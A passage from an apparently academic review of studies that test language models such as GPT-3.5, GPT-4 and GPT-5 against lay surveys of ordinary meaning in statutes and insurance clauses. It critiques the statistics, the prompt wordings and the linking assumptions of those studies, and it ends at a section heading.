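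Most researchers use a bootstrap to get a confidence interval for the agreement score. They draw items at random from their list, with replacement, until they have a new list of the same length, and recompute the score. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95 per cent of the scores as the interval. If several items share a feature, such as the same policy clause, they are not independent, and the researcher should draw whole groups instead of single items.

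Eriksson and colleagues used 150 scenarios, made up of 15 behaviours in 10 situations each. The models seemed to judge differences between societies better for behaviours that people consider vulgar. For GPT-5.4, the correlation behind this finding was 0.51. When the researchers resampled whole behaviours, the interval was wide, from 0.08 to 0.65, because they had 15 cases rather than 150.

All these intervals assume that the tested items are a random draw from the questions of interest, the same assumption made in going from survey to courtroom. Even if that holds, a judge has only one item to decide, and a prediction for a single item can be imprecise. Suppose a fitted line reaches an $R^2$ of 0.6 on a survey like the one in the noise-ceiling example, where the observed shares have a variance of 0.095. The unexplained variance is $0.4 \times 0.095 = 0.038$, a standard deviation of about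 0.19. If the line predicts that 70 per cent of people would call a new loss covered, the rough 95 per cent range for the survey result is from about 32 to 100 per cent.

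## Is a bicycle a vehicle? GPT-3.5 against a survey of 2,800 people

In 1958 the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Tobia surveyed ordinary people on such cases in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*. In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, Engel and McAdams (2024) asked a language model about the same objects and compared its answers with his survey results.

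### Tobia's survey

Tobia recruited Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The group relevant here answered yes or no to questions such as "Is a car a vehicle?" for 25 objects, without being shown a rule about vehicles in a park. Other groups classified the objects using a dictionary definition or samples of the word in use. For these groups, Tobia replaced "vehicle" with an invented word so that they could not rely on what they already knew.

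The share of respondents who called an object a vehicle was 97 per cent for a truck, 88 for a golf cart, 74 for an airplane, 67 for a bicycle, 51 for an electric wheelchair, 45 for a canoe, 32 for a skateboard, 19 for a drone and 5 for crutches. About 7 per cent said that a vehicle is not a vehicle, presumably through carelessness. Tobia also ran the study with 96 US judges and 232 law students, and their answers looked much like those of laypeople. He concluded that there may be no clear fact about whether an object like the canoe is a vehicle in the ordinary meaning of the word.

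Engel and McAdams attribute these percentages to 2,835 people, but that is the total for Tobia's whole experiment, which covered ten words and four conditions. That leaves about 71 people for each combination. The percentages Engel and McAdams print are all multiples of 1/73, so about 73 people judged each object. The bicycle's 67 per cent therefore has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. This error matters little for the comparison as a whole, because the percentages differ so much between objects that the noise ceiling on $R^2$ is still about 0.98.

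Lee and Mouritsen, who advocate corpus methods, object that Tobia's data leave out context and that surveys give no privileged access to what speakers know about their language. Engel and McAdams grant that surveys are imperfect but still prefer Tobia's as a benchmark, partly because laypeople, law students and judges agreed closely, and partly because other methods have since produced much the same ranking of the objects.

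### Why GPT-3.5 Turbo, and why 100 runs

Engel and McAdams wanted a distribution of replies because a single reply does not show how close the runner-up was. If three possible readings received 35, 33 and 32 per cent of the replies, the most common one would lack a majority.

They ran their tests around January 2024 and chose GPT-3.5 Turbo over the newer GPT-4. They feared that GPT-4 was more accurate because it favoured the leading answer more strongly, which would hide the minority answers they were looking for. They did not test GPT-4 to check this.

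GPT-3.5 Turbo's token probabilities were not readily available, so the study estimated them by running each prompt 100 times at a temperature of 1. It used the share of yes answers as a proxy for the general population. Because the model did not always follow the instruction to answer only yes or no, the study requested 110 to 150 replies per object and kept the first 100 usable ones. The whole study took 42,500 requests and cost about $50.

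### Four prompts

| What the model had to do | What it returned | p-value of the difference from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the object is a vehicle | Always "yes" for 11 objects, always "no" for 3 | 0.0054 |
| Define "vehicle", then classify the object | Always "yes" for 12 objects | 0.0018 |
| Estimate the percentage of survey participants who said yes | Averages near 50 for almost every object | 0.0019 |
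| Make the same estimate in one of seven phrases | Close to the survey for likely vehicles, too high for several unlikely ones | 0.2798 |

When asked directly, the model classified a bicycle as a vehicle in all 100 runs, although a third of Tobia's respondents disagreed. It also classified the wheelchair, the toy car and the drone as vehicles more than 85 per cent of the time. Asking for a definition first made the answers more extreme, although this technique often improves a model's reasoning.

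Engel and McAdams next told the model that 2,835 participants had answered the question and asked what percentage had said yes, instead of asking for its own view. Individual replies ranged from 0 to 100, and the average for every object was near the middle. They suspected that language models handle words better than numbers, so they replaced the percentage with seven phrases running from "(almost) none" through "about half of them" to "(almost) all". They call this version a success but warn that it still tends to count too many things as vehicles.

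The p-values come from a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which is a weak check on agreement. It compares the 25 human percentages with the 25 model percentages, ignoring which object each belongs to, and finds the cut-off where the two lists differ most in how many percentages fall below it. A model that assigned the human percentages to the objects in reverse order, calling crutches a vehicle 97 times in 100 and a truck 5 times, would pass perfectly. The test also has little power with so few objects. A p-value of 0.28 means that the lists differ by about seven objects out of 25 at that cut-off, and only a difference of ten or more would bring the p-value below 0.05. Engel and McAdams acknowledge that failing to find a difference does not prove that the distributions are the same.

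The test can miss large disagreements, such as the one over drones. With the seven-phrase prompt, the model gave a 75.67 per cent probability that a drone is a vehicle, while 19 per cent of people in the survey said it was. Engel and McAdams nevertheless use the drone to illustrate how a court might apply their method, by having the court tell a drone's owner that GPT considers drones vehicles with 75.67 per cent probability. Judged against the survey, their own benchmark, that court would be wrong about what most people think.

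A correlation or an average error across objects would have been more informative. Tobia reports that laypeople who used only a dictionary definition of "vehicle" differed from ordinary judgment by about 22 percentage points on average, and those who used corpus data by about 24. Engel and McAdams report no average difference for GPT, so we can't tell from their results whether GPT predicts ordinary judgment better than people using a dictionary do.

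The 75.67 also depends on a linking function that they do not defend. Their reported averages fit a scale on which the seven phrases count as 0, 16.7, 33.3, 50, 66.7, 83.3 and 100 per cent, so "few" means a third of people and "very few" a sixth. Someone who took "few" to mean 15 per cent would get lower figures for the doubtful objects from the same replies.

### Adding the rule or its purpose

Tobia's participants judged the word "vehicle" on its own, but courts interpret words within rules. Engel and McAdams therefore took the seven-phrase prompt and told the model they were asking because of a rule against vehicles in the park. This lowered most of the figures, including the drone's from 76 to 55, although the overall shift was only weakly significant (p = 0.075).

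Engel and McAdams then compared five rules: the park ban, a drunk-driving offence, strict liability for accidents, a longer sentence for crimes committed with a vehicle, and a census of vehicles owned. Cars, trucks and airplanes scored high under all five, while pogo sticks, zip lines and crutches scored low. The bicycle's score ranged from 70 for drunk driving to 82 for the longer sentence, and the stroller's varied by 16 points. Objects were somewhat more likely to count as vehicles under the criminal rules. Engel and McAdams find this disturbing because courts traditionally read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

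To study purpose, the researchers kept the park ban and varied the reason for it: noise and fumes, accidents, lack of space, damage to the grass, crowding by outsiders, or lost beauty. With the prompt that had worked earlier, the model now counted too many objects as vehicles, so they changed the prompt to have the model first list five objects that participants would have named. Purpose made little difference. One of the largest gaps was for the pogo stick, at 36 when the reason was annoyance and 50 when it was accidents. No difference between two purposes for a single object was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

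Engel and McAdams infer, without human data, that the purpose of the ban would probably make little difference to the general public either. Their prompt describes an experiment in which 2,835 people read a rule and its justification, but nobody ran that experiment. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), argue that each way of querying a model needs its own validation, and the purpose prompt had none. But they approve of checking a model against an outside benchmark, and find it striking that three of the four original prompts failed the check.

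### Do 100 runs resemble 100 people?

Engel and McAdams treat the spread of GPT's replies as comparable to the spread of answers in a human sample. They reason that people's answers vary because questions are hard and considerations compete, and that Engel's earlier work found similar influences on GPT. But the two kinds of variation have different causes. Tobia's respondents differed in what they had read, where they had grown up and how strictly they used the word "vehicle". The model's 100 runs used the same network and prompt, and differed only in the random choice of words.

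The model's answers could still match the survey even if repeated runs are not like different people. Suppose that 70 per cent of writers treat canoes as vehicles. A model trained to predict text without information about who wrote it would do best by giving "yes" a probability of about 0.7, so its probabilities would reflect the disagreement among writers. This requires that people write about the question, that they write roughly what they would tell a pollster, and that later training doesn't change the probabilities. GPT-3.5 Turbo had been through such later training, and it answered "yes" for the bicycle in all 100 runs, as one would expect if that training had changed the probabilities.

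With the seven-phrase prompt, each reply is a forecast of the whole survey. The spread across runs therefore shows how much the forecasts vary, which may be unrelated to how much people disagree. If the model had answered "many" every time, the estimate would have been 67 per cent with no spread, and that estimate would have been almost exactly right for the bicycle. So the reason for preferring GPT-3.5 Turbo, its more varied replies, does not apply to the prompt that worked best. A model that forecast surveys more accurately would have been a better choice.

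Each of Tobia's participants judged all 25 objects, so one can check whether the people who accept canoes as vehicles also accept life rafts. Engel and McAdams asked GPT-3.5 about each object separately, so no reply about canoes is paired with a reply about rafts. According to Grimmelmann and colleagues, Johannes Kruse's follow-up, *The Ordinary Meaning Bot* (2025), tries to approximate how individual respondents answer instead of asking GPT for the overall share.

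Engel and McAdams recognise that, unlike surveying more people, running a prompt another thousand times costs almost nothing. A researcher can therefore make any difference between two prompts statistically significant, even one between 81 and 82 per cent. They conclude that significance is not a meaningful criterion for comparing GPT's answers with each other, and that a difference should be judged by whether it is large enough to matter legally.

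### One word, and a survey already in print

Engel and McAdams tried four prompts on the survey and kept the one that fitted best. When a prompt is chosen this way, part of its fit is usually luck that will not recur with other words. Suppose four prompts each have a true correlation of 0.6 with human answers, and chance shifts each measured correlation independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of the four will show a correlation of about 0.7 on average, but only about 0.6 on new words. In this study the winning prompt was well ahead of the others, so luck is probably not the whole explanation, but its fit to "vehicle" is still not a reliable estimate of its fit to other words.

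They partly answer this objection. They say that one success does not validate the prompt, that they used only one benchmark, built on one noun, and that many more such tests are needed before judges cite GPT in opinions. Until then, they recommend using it only alongside other evidence. Data for one such test already existed, since Tobia had also surveyed people on nine other words, including "weapon", "furniture" and "labor", with 25 objects each. Choosing the prompt on "vehicle" and then scoring it on those nine would have shown how much of the agreement carried over to other words.

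Tobia's article was also public before OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, so the model may have trained on it. The prompt quoted the article's sample size, which could have helped the model recall the results. Direct recall seems unlikely, since the article shows most of the percentages only in charts and the model was so far off on the drone. It is harder to rule out that the model was familiar with the example more generally, since Engel and McAdams found 2,602 law journal articles that mention a vehicle and a park in the same sentence. Few disputed words have been written about nearly that much, so a model might do worse on an obscure term in a statute.

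### After GPT-3.5

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the older of OpenAI's two models when Engel and McAdams used it, and by late 2026 it is several generations out of date. Neither its mistake about drones nor its success with the seven phrases is good evidence about current models. Even its trouble with percentages may not apply to other models, since GPT-4 handled them fairly well in Meister and colleagues' tests on opinion surveys. Anyone repeating the study with a current model would first have to compare the prompts again, preferably on words other than "vehicle". In October 2025, Purushothama and colleagues compared models with lay readers on a larger scale, using insurance clauses.

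## Insurance disputes: fifteen models against a survey of lay readers

Tobia asked people about single words, but an insurance dispute usually depends on a phrase in a clause and the facts of one loss. Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues collected lay readings of 138 such disputes for *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation* (2023). Purushothama and colleagues later gave the same disputes to fifteen language models, in what they describe as the most extensive test so far of language models for legal interpretation.

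### 138 claims and 1,338 readers

Waldon and colleagues adapted their clauses from consumer material published by a global home and car insurer. They wrote 46 scenarios, each in three versions. In one scenario, Tom's policy covers wind damage, defined as damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph. The researchers expected most people to say Tom was covered if a wind above that speed damaged his roof, but not if a ringing phone startled him into dropping his toolbox on the roof while the same wind was blowing. In the version they considered controversial, the wind drives waves from a lake into the house, so the answer depends on whether damage "from" wind includes damage the wind causes indirectly.

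Each participant read three claims from different scenarios, one of each version, and answered yes, no or can't decide to whether the policy covered the loss. They then estimated how many of 100 people would agree with them and rated their own confidence.

Purushothama and colleagues give the number of participants as 1,338 in one place and 1,346 in another. The two figures reflect successive exclusions described in the original paper. Waldon and colleagues recruited 1,380 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. They dropped 34 people who gave the unexpected answer to both of their clear claims, which left 1,346, and then 8 more who reported a different native language, which left 1,338. These participants judged three claims each, for a total of 4,014 answers, or about 29 per claim.

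For claims the researchers thought were clearly covered, 89 per cent of participants' answers were yes, but for claims they thought were clearly not covered, only 72 per cent were no. In a few scenarios, people said yes about equally often to all three versions. Waldon and colleagues suggest that they may have misjudged some items and that participants may have wanted the policyholder to win. If sympathy did affect the answers, the share of people who said yes reflects both what they think the clause means and who they think deserves the money. A model could then match people's understanding of the clause and still answer yes less often than they do.

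### Forecasting other people's answers

On the controversial claims, participants overestimated how many others would agree with them by 15 percentage points on average, with a 95 per cent interval of 14 to 16.5. Across claims, the average estimate rose by only about a fifth of a point for each additional percentage point of actual agreement. An earlier study by Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), which used only four test items, had found that both laypeople and American judges overestimated agreement with their own views.

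When a contract term is unclear, courts traditionally favour the party that did not write the contract, which in an insurance case is normally the policyholder. A judge who assumes that everyone shares his reading of a clause may wrongly call it clear. To correct that mistake, he needs to know how many people disagree, so a model that gives only the majority answer would not help.

Waldon and colleagues tested whether text-davinci-003, a 2022 InstructGPT-type model from OpenAI, could predict the share of people who said a claim was covered. The model read each claim and completed a sentence about how many of 100 randomly sampled English speakers would consider it covered. The researchers steered it towards eleven answers ("none", "ten", "twenty" and so on up to "everyone") and averaged the results of 15 runs.

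Without examples, the model answered "ninety" 64 per cent of the time and "eighty" 34 per cent of the time, and its $R^2$ with the survey was 0.19. This must be the squared correlation, since forecasts that were nearly always 80 or 90 would do very badly if scored directly against the survey. With nine solved examples from other scenarios, $R^2$ on the remaining claims rose to 0.33, but the model still forecast too many yes answers. In one claim, lightning causes a power cut, and a homeowner takes a candle to his attic, drops it and burns most of the roof. Only 3 per cent of participants thought that his storm cover paid for this, but the model's most frequent forecast was "ninety".

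Purushothama and colleagues summarize this result as InstructGPT predicting too much consensus. But in the candle case, the forecast and the survey both showed near-unanimity, in opposite directions. The model's error was predicting that people would say "covered" almost regardless of the facts.

### Nine wordings of one question

Purushothama and colleagues tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) and 14 open models. The open models ranged from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 3.3 (December 2024), with up to 70 billion parameters. Most were base models or had received only limited further training, and none was a reasoning model. Purushothama and colleagues chose these models to test Newsom's argument from training data, which makes the study a weaker test of the chatbots a judge would use. They say their results may underestimate what models can do.

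Each prompt gave the clause and the loss, told the model to consider only how ordinary speakers of English would understand the disputed term, and then asked about coverage. The researchers used nine wordings, all meant to have the same content. The last column of the table below gives, for each wording, the share of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim in which it produced the minority answer, meaning the answer the model gave to fewer of the nine wordings.

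| Wording | Question | Output that means "covered" | Minority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/No | Is he covered, yes or no? | yes | 9% |
| No/Yes | Is he covered, no or yes? | yes | 13% |
| Negation | Is he not covered? | no | 24% |
| Agreement | Do you agree that he is covered? | yes | 24% |
| Agreement with negation | Do you agree that he is not covered? | no | 50% |
| Disagreement | Do you disagree that he is covered? | no | 61% |
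| Disagreement with negation | Do you disagree that he is not covered? | yes | 44% |
| Options | A. Covered. B. Not covered. | A | 39% |
| Options flipped | A. Not covered. B. Covered. | B | 24% |

The researchers ended the prompt with a cue such as "Final answer is:" and recorded the probabilities of the first token, rather than having the models write out full answers. They added together the probabilities of the capitalized and uncapitalized forms of "yes", and did the same for "no". They also read all 1,242 written responses from the Llama 3.1 70B base model. In 97 per cent of cases, the answer with the higher first-token probability matched the answer a human reader would take from the text. It did not match the text in 10 cases, and most of the remaining responses were incoherent or contradictory.

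On the plain Yes/No wording, three models gave one answer to all 138 claims. Both versions of Llama 3.2 1B always answered "covered", and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct always answered "not covered". Three more each gave the same answer at least 92 per cent of the time. The paper compares such models to a stopped clock. Most people said "covered" on 84 of the 138 claims, so the 1B models matched the majority 61 per cent of the time without distinguishing between claims.

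Purushothama and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the same judgment on all nine wordings. This happened in 9 of the 2,070 combinations: five times with GPT-4, three times with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and once with Ministral 8B.

The number is so low partly because a claim fails if even one of its nine answers differs. GPT-4 gave the same judgment on at least eight wordings for 68 of the 138 claims, and on at least seven for 125. Four wordings produced two thirds of all the minority answers: the two that ask whether the model disagrees, the one that asks it to agree with a negative, and the first list of options. Without those four, GPT-4 was unanimous on 92 of the 138 claims. Leaving out the worst wordings after seeing the results makes the models look more consistent. But a judge is much more likely to ask "Is he covered?" than "Do you disagree that he is not covered?", and the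 authors acknowledge that people find the double negative hard too. The survey used only one wording, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' inconsistency.

Some of the flips show a bias toward a particular word. A program that always output "yes", or "A" when it had options, would judge the claim covered on five of the nine wordings and not covered on four. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct split five to four on 129 of the 138 claims, which is consistent with such a bias. The large models may instead have misprocessed a negation. On the double-negative wording, GPT-4's probabilities for "covered" fell as the share of people who said "covered" rose. A model that ignored one of the two negatives would produce this pattern even if it interpreted the clause as people do.

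The nine wordings test both reading the question and judging the clause, so a failure on a convoluted wording is only weak evidence that a model judges the clause badly. A litigant could still exploit such failures, as the authors warn, by rewording the question until the model gives the desired answer. Consistent answers are not necessarily good ones, either. The Llama 3.2 1B base model gave the same answer to all five easier wordings on 109 claims, more than GPT-4 did, although its probabilities were practically unrelated to people's answers.

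### From two probabilities to a share of people

To compare the models with the survey, Purushothama and colleagues reduced each model's output on a claim to one number,

$$\Delta = p(\text{Covered}) - p(\text{NotCovered})$$

which runs from −1 to 1. Their linking hypothesis is that the share of people who say "covered" rises in a straight line with $\Delta$, and under perfect agreement the line would be

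$$\text{share} = 0.5\,\Delta + 0.5$$

When the two probabilities add up to 1, $0.5\,\Delta + 0.5$ equals $p(\text{Covered})$. The ideal line therefore describes a model whose probability of "covered" matches the proportion of people who answer "covered".

They expect such a line because a token probability resembles a poll result. It reflects how often a word would follow in similar contexts, much as a survey share reflects how often a person would give an answer. They concede that the assumption is difficult to justify and that they did not validate it separately. The analogy is also weakest for GPT-4, which had the most training beyond text prediction.

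The authors tried four versions of the link, which differ in how they treat probability that goes to neither answer. The first version uses $\Delta$, which is 0.10 in the earlier example, where "yes" got 0.30, "no" got 0.20 and other openings got the rest. The second uses $p(\text{Covered})$ alone, which is 0.30. The third divides that by the sum of the two answers' probabilities, which gives 0.60, and the fourth divides $\Delta$ by the same sum, which gives 0.20. The $R^2$ values hardly changed across versions, and the authors take this as a sign that the linking hypothesis is robust to small changes in formulation.

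Comparing the four versions is a weak test, though. The third and fourth always have the same $R^2$, because one is twice the other minus 1. When a model puts nearly all its probability on the two answers, as GPT-4 apparently did, all four versions are straight-line transformations of each other and must fit equally well. GPT-4's $R^2$ was 0.60 in all four. The comparison shows that leftover probability made little difference, but it doesn't test whether a straight line is the right shape, because all four versions use one. The authors acknowledge that a different monotonic link might fit better.

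### The best fit

The table gives the most favourable wording for some of the models. Each threshold is the value of $\Delta$ at which the model's fitted line crosses a human share of 0.5, and the majority-agreement figures use that threshold.

| Model | Wording | $R^2$ | Slope | Threshold | Majority agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Yes/No | 0.60 | 0.26 | −0.25 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Yes/No | 0.52 | 0.65 | −0.28 | 79% |
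| Ministral 8B Instruct | Yes/No | 0.27 | 0.97 | −0.11 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B base | Options flipped | 0.25 | 2.0 | −0.17 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Options | 0.20 | 1.1 | −0.36 | 67% |
| Always "covered" | | | | | 61% |

Only the two largest instruction-tuned models had an $R^2$ above 0.5. Sampling error in the survey explains little of the models' shortfall from an $R^2$ of 1, since the noise ceiling for a survey of this size is probably around 0.95. By the standard approximation, the 95 per cent interval for GPT-4's $R^2$ runs from 0.49 to 0.70. This assumes that the 138 claims are independent, but they come in 46 sets of three that share a clause. If each set counted as one item, the interval would run from about 0.39 to 0.76. GPT-4's lead over Llama 3.3 is well within that uncertainty.

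The paper does not print the intercept of GPT-4's line, but it follows from the slope and the threshold. The line passes through a share of 0.5 at $\Delta = -0.25$, so the intercept is $0.5 + 0.26 \times 0.25 = 0.565$, and the line is

$$\text{share} = 0.565 + 0.26\,\Delta$$

| $\Delta$ | Share on the ideal line | Share on GPT-4's fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 30% |
| −0.25 | 38% | 50% |
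| 0 | 50% | 56% |
| 0.85 | 92% | 79% |
| 1 | 100% | 82% |

The line predicts that about 30 per cent of people would say a claim was covered when GPT-4 was certain it was not, and about 82 per cent when GPT-4 was certain it was. GPT-4's probabilities were therefore far too extreme to read as percentages of people. Meister and colleagues found the same problem when models answered opinion surveys. A judge who took a near-certain "no" from GPT-4 to mean that the clause was clear would make the mistake that Waldon and colleagues found in their human readers.

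The 30 per cent is reasonable as an average. In the versions that the researchers thought were plainly not covered, up to 28 per cent of people said yes. But it fits individual claims badly, because GPT-4's line cannot predict a share below 30 per cent for any claim, and only 3 per cent of people said the candle fire was storm damage.

Llama 3.3's line has the opposite problem. Its intercept, calculated the same way, is about 0.68. The model's highest probability for "covered" was 0.85, which makes $\Delta$ at least 0.70, where the line predicts that 114 per cent of people would say yes. A link that flattened near 0 and 100 per cent would avoid impossible predictions and might fit better.

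The proxy claim requires only that the answers be evidence, so Purushothama and colleagues set too strict a standard for it when they argue that a tool which is wrong about the majority in one case out of six defeats its purpose. Suppose that GPT-4's errors are equally common in both directions, and that someone knows only that most people say "covered" on 61 per cent of such claims. If GPT-4's output on a claim is above the threshold, that person should raise the probability that most people say "covered" to about 88 per cent. If the output is below the threshold, the probability should fall to about 24 per cent. This is much more informative than the imagined model earlier, whose "yes" raised the probability only from 50 to 53 per cent. Eric Martínez, in *Traditional and Computational Canons* (2025), found a similar rate of agreement for GPT-4 on terms from decided cases.

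These calculations assume that GPT-4 would do as well on the judge's claim as it did on the 138 in the survey, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

### A threshold taken from the answers

The researchers set GPT-4's threshold by fitting a line to the same 138 claims they then used to measure its majority agreement. They call this an oracle threshold because setting it requires the human answers. In principle, such a threshold will do slightly worse on new claims, but with 138 claims and only two fitted numbers, the loss is probably small. Choosing among nine wordings didn't help GPT-4 much either, since its best wording was the plainest one, which the researchers used as their default.

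The bigger problem is that, in practice, a judge using GPT-4 has no way of knowing about the fitted threshold of −0.25 and would naturally take the model's plain answer, which amounts to a threshold of 0. GPT-4 could then give "covered" a probability of only 0.38, and so answer "no", on a claim where the fitted line puts the public at an even split. The paper reports 83 per cent only for the fitted threshold.

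For some models, whether the output is useful depends on the threshold. When asked whether it agreed that the policyholder was not covered, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct almost always answered "not covered", although its probabilities partly predicted people's answers ($R^2 = 0.26$). A researcher with survey data could make use of those probabilities by shifting the threshold, but a chatbot user would see the same answer almost every time.

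### Paint from a bathtub

Purushothama and colleagues give one example where the models' answers were far from the survey's. Belinda's home insurance covers "Escape of Water", which it defines as damage from water that flows suddenly and unexpectedly from an "internal source", such as a burst pipe or a faulty appliance. Belinda, a sculptor, fills an upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in. The tub cracks, and the paint seeps through the floor and damages her walls. Only 17 per cent of participants, about five in thirty, said the policy covered this.

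GPT-4's $\Delta$ was 0.85. If its two probabilities added up to about 1, it gave "covered" roughly 92 per cent and "not covered" 8 per cent. The ideal line then gives a predicted human share of 92 per cent, and the fitted line gives $0.565 + 0.26 \times 0.85$, or about 79 per cent. Even after using the whole survey to correct GPT-4's scale, a researcher would have overestimated the human figure of 17 per cent by 62 points. Sampling error can't account for that, since the margin with thirty answers is about 13 points. The error is also about three times the typical distance of a claim from GPT-4's line.

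The prompt asked GPT-4 to consider only how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and then whether Belinda was covered. A bathtub inside the house is an internal source, so a reader who took the instruction literally might well say yes, despite the obvious objection that paint is not water. The survey participants read the same clause and loss without that instruction, and answered whether they thought the claim was covered under Escape of Water as it appeared in the policy.

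This difference affects the whole comparison. Every prompt to the models singled out a disputed term and asked how ordinary speakers understand it, while the survey questions did neither, so some of the disagreement between the models and the survey may come from how the questions were asked. One could check this by giving GPT-4 the survey question word for word and seeing whether its answer about the paint changed. A judge who asks a model about one phrase from a clause runs the same risk, since the phrase the parties dispute may not be the one that decides how ordinary people read the policy.

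### Clear claims and disputed claims

A third of the claims were meant to be clearly covered and another third clearly not covered. A model can therefore score well just by telling these two groups apart, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of that score.

For a fitted line, $R^2$ equals the squared slope times the variance of $\Delta$, divided by the variance of the human shares. $\Delta$ lies between −1 and 1, so its variance is at most 1. GPT-4's slope was 0.26 and its $R^2$ was 0.60, so the variance of the human shares is at most $0.26^2/0.60$, or about 0.11. The average share of yes answers was 89 per cent for the "covered" versions and at most 28 per cent for the "not covered" ones. The variance of the three averages would be smallest if the average for the controversial versions were halfway between the other two, and it would then be about 0.062, or about 55 per cent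 of the maximum variance of the human shares.

So a predictor given only each claim's version, without the clause or the loss, would reach an $R^2$ of at least about 0.55. GPT-4 reached 0.60. Its fit could therefore come almost entirely from sorting claims into plainly covered, plainly not covered and in between, with little ability to predict how people divide within each group, or it could come from both. The paper reports one $R^2$ for all the claims together, not one for each version.

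The three labels are also a useful human baseline, because Waldon and colleagues assigned them by intuition before they had any data. The labels predicted the survey about as well as GPT-4 did, and possibly better. Predicting the answers was easier for them than it would be for a judge, since they wrote each claim to fit its label. Even so, the paper's only baseline, always answering "covered", is a weak test of a tool that is supposed to improve on a judge's own sense of the language.

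Courts should care most about how closely the models match lay readers on the controversial claims, since parties seldom litigate clear-cut ones. With only 46 controversial claims, any estimate of that match would be imprecise. All the clauses derive from consumer home, vehicle and personal insurance, and Purushothama and colleagues note that nobody has shown the scenarios to be representative of real contract disputes. The result may not carry over to a criminal statute or a contract between companies.

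### An option that only people had

Participants could answer "can't decide", but the models had to choose between yes and no. Suppose 45 per cent of participants say yes (covered), 35 per cent say no and 20 per cent can't decide. Yes is the most common answer, although its share is only 0.45. A model that reproduced the gap between yes and no exactly would have a $\Delta$ of 0.10, for which the ideal line predicts a share of 0.55, so the model would be counted as wrong by 10 points. A model also can't report that the clause is unclear, except through probabilities that a chatbot user never sees.

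Researchers can offer models the third option. LegalBench, a public collection of legal tests for language models, includes a 138-item insurance task that appears to use the same claims. According to *Thomson* (2026), the model answers yes, no or "it's ambiguous", and "ambiguous" counts as correct where the crowd workers disagreed strongly.

Some evidence suggests that models would use such an option sensibly. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) gave models questions that three people had also answered, with "uncertain" as a third choice for both. Every model chose "uncertain" more often when only two of the three people agreed than when all three did, and more often still when all three answers differed. Most models also overused it, so the most common mismatch was a model choosing "uncertain" where a person had taken a side. With only three people per question, these are coarse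 measures of disagreement, and the questions concerned legal philosophy rather than insurance clauses. But the result suggests that an explicit "can't decide" option might have given Purushothama and colleagues information that forced answers concealed.

LegalBench also makes it more likely that newer models were trained on the claims, and perhaps the answers. Purushothama and colleagues didn't check for this. They list a training cut-off of December 2023 for GPT-4, after the survey's publication, but they used a version dated June 2023, and the survey appeared in conference proceedings that July. GPT-4 is therefore less likely to have been trained on the materials than the listed date would imply, unless they were online earlier. Llama 3.3, whose cut-off was also December 2023, could have been trained on them. Exposure would most likely make a model look better than it is, so it could inflate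 the good results but would not explain the poor ones.

### GPT-5 with and without reasoning

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, a paper for the computational linguistics conference CoNLL, Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026) tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5 (released in August 2025), with and without reasoning. They collected new human answers to claims based on the same materials and used fewer rewordings than the earlier study. According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to rewording, but its correlation with human judgment was still lacking.

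Instability under rewording, the more dramatic of the earlier findings, may therefore be largely a weakness of older models. That would make sense if many of the flips came from misreading a convoluted question, since a model that works through the wording step by step is less likely to miss a negation. The fit to human answers is a separate question, and "lacking" could mean somewhat better or somewhat worse than GPT-4's 0.60. The new human answers strengthen the comparison because GPT-5 can't have seen them in training, although it may have seen the older claims and results.

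A steadier model might still differ from people for at least two possible reasons. One is that a reasoning model works out what the policy literally covers, while survey participants partly follow their sympathies. If so, the model might read the clause carefully and still poorly predict what ordinary people would say about it. The other is that developers train many reasoning models on problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics, and reward them for correct answers. That may teach a model to settle on a single answer even where people legitimately differ.

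*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2026) partly supports the second explanation. It found that reasoning trained in this way made models worse at predicting how much human annotators disagree, while step-by-step prompting improved the predictions of models trained on human feedback. Neither result concerns insurance or shows why GPT-5 departed from the survey. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could ask GPT-5 for its own reading of each claim and, separately, for the percentage of people who would say "covered". If only the model's own reading differed from people's, its forecasts should be much closer to the survey than its readings are.

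## Contract disputes and judges' questions: what rewording does to the answer

The nine wordings in the insurance study included some that no judge would use. Other researchers have reworded questions from decided cases, two of them while arguing that courts should adopt language models.

### The case for asking a model

In *Generative Interpretation*, Arbel and Hoffman (2024) argue that courts should use language models to estimate what the parties to a contract meant. They share the view of most judges and scholars that interpreting a contract means predicting what the parties would have said about a disputed phrase when they signed. They think courts do this expensively and not very well. After Hurricane Katrina, policyholders and insurers fought over whether "flood" in an exclusion clause covered water from levees that failed because of human negligence. A federal appeals court consulted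 four dictionaries, an encyclopedia and two treatises before deciding that it did, and critics still accused the court of siding with business.

A model costs almost nothing to run, so a homeowner can ask it the same questions as an insurer can. Arbel and Hoffman ask only whether the method is good enough for ordinary cases in courts that are short of time and money. They don't claim that it always beats careful linguistic analysis, and they leave the decision to the judge. They concede that a "leading prompt" can steer a model towards a desired answer, but briefs, testimony and jury instructions frame questions too. A judge who cites one dictionary doesn't reveal which others she passed over. If she uses a model and publishes its name, version, settings and prompt, either side can repeat the query and try a different one. On this argument, a model only has to be harder to misuse than dictionaries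 and intuition are.

Judges in contract disputes want to know what two particular parties meant, whereas the claim that model answers can stand in for human judgment is about a group of people. What the parties meant is close to what the group would understand for a home insurance policy, which ordinary people buy in large numbers, but the two may differ greatly for a contract that specialists negotiated.

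### Seven contracts and twenty wordings

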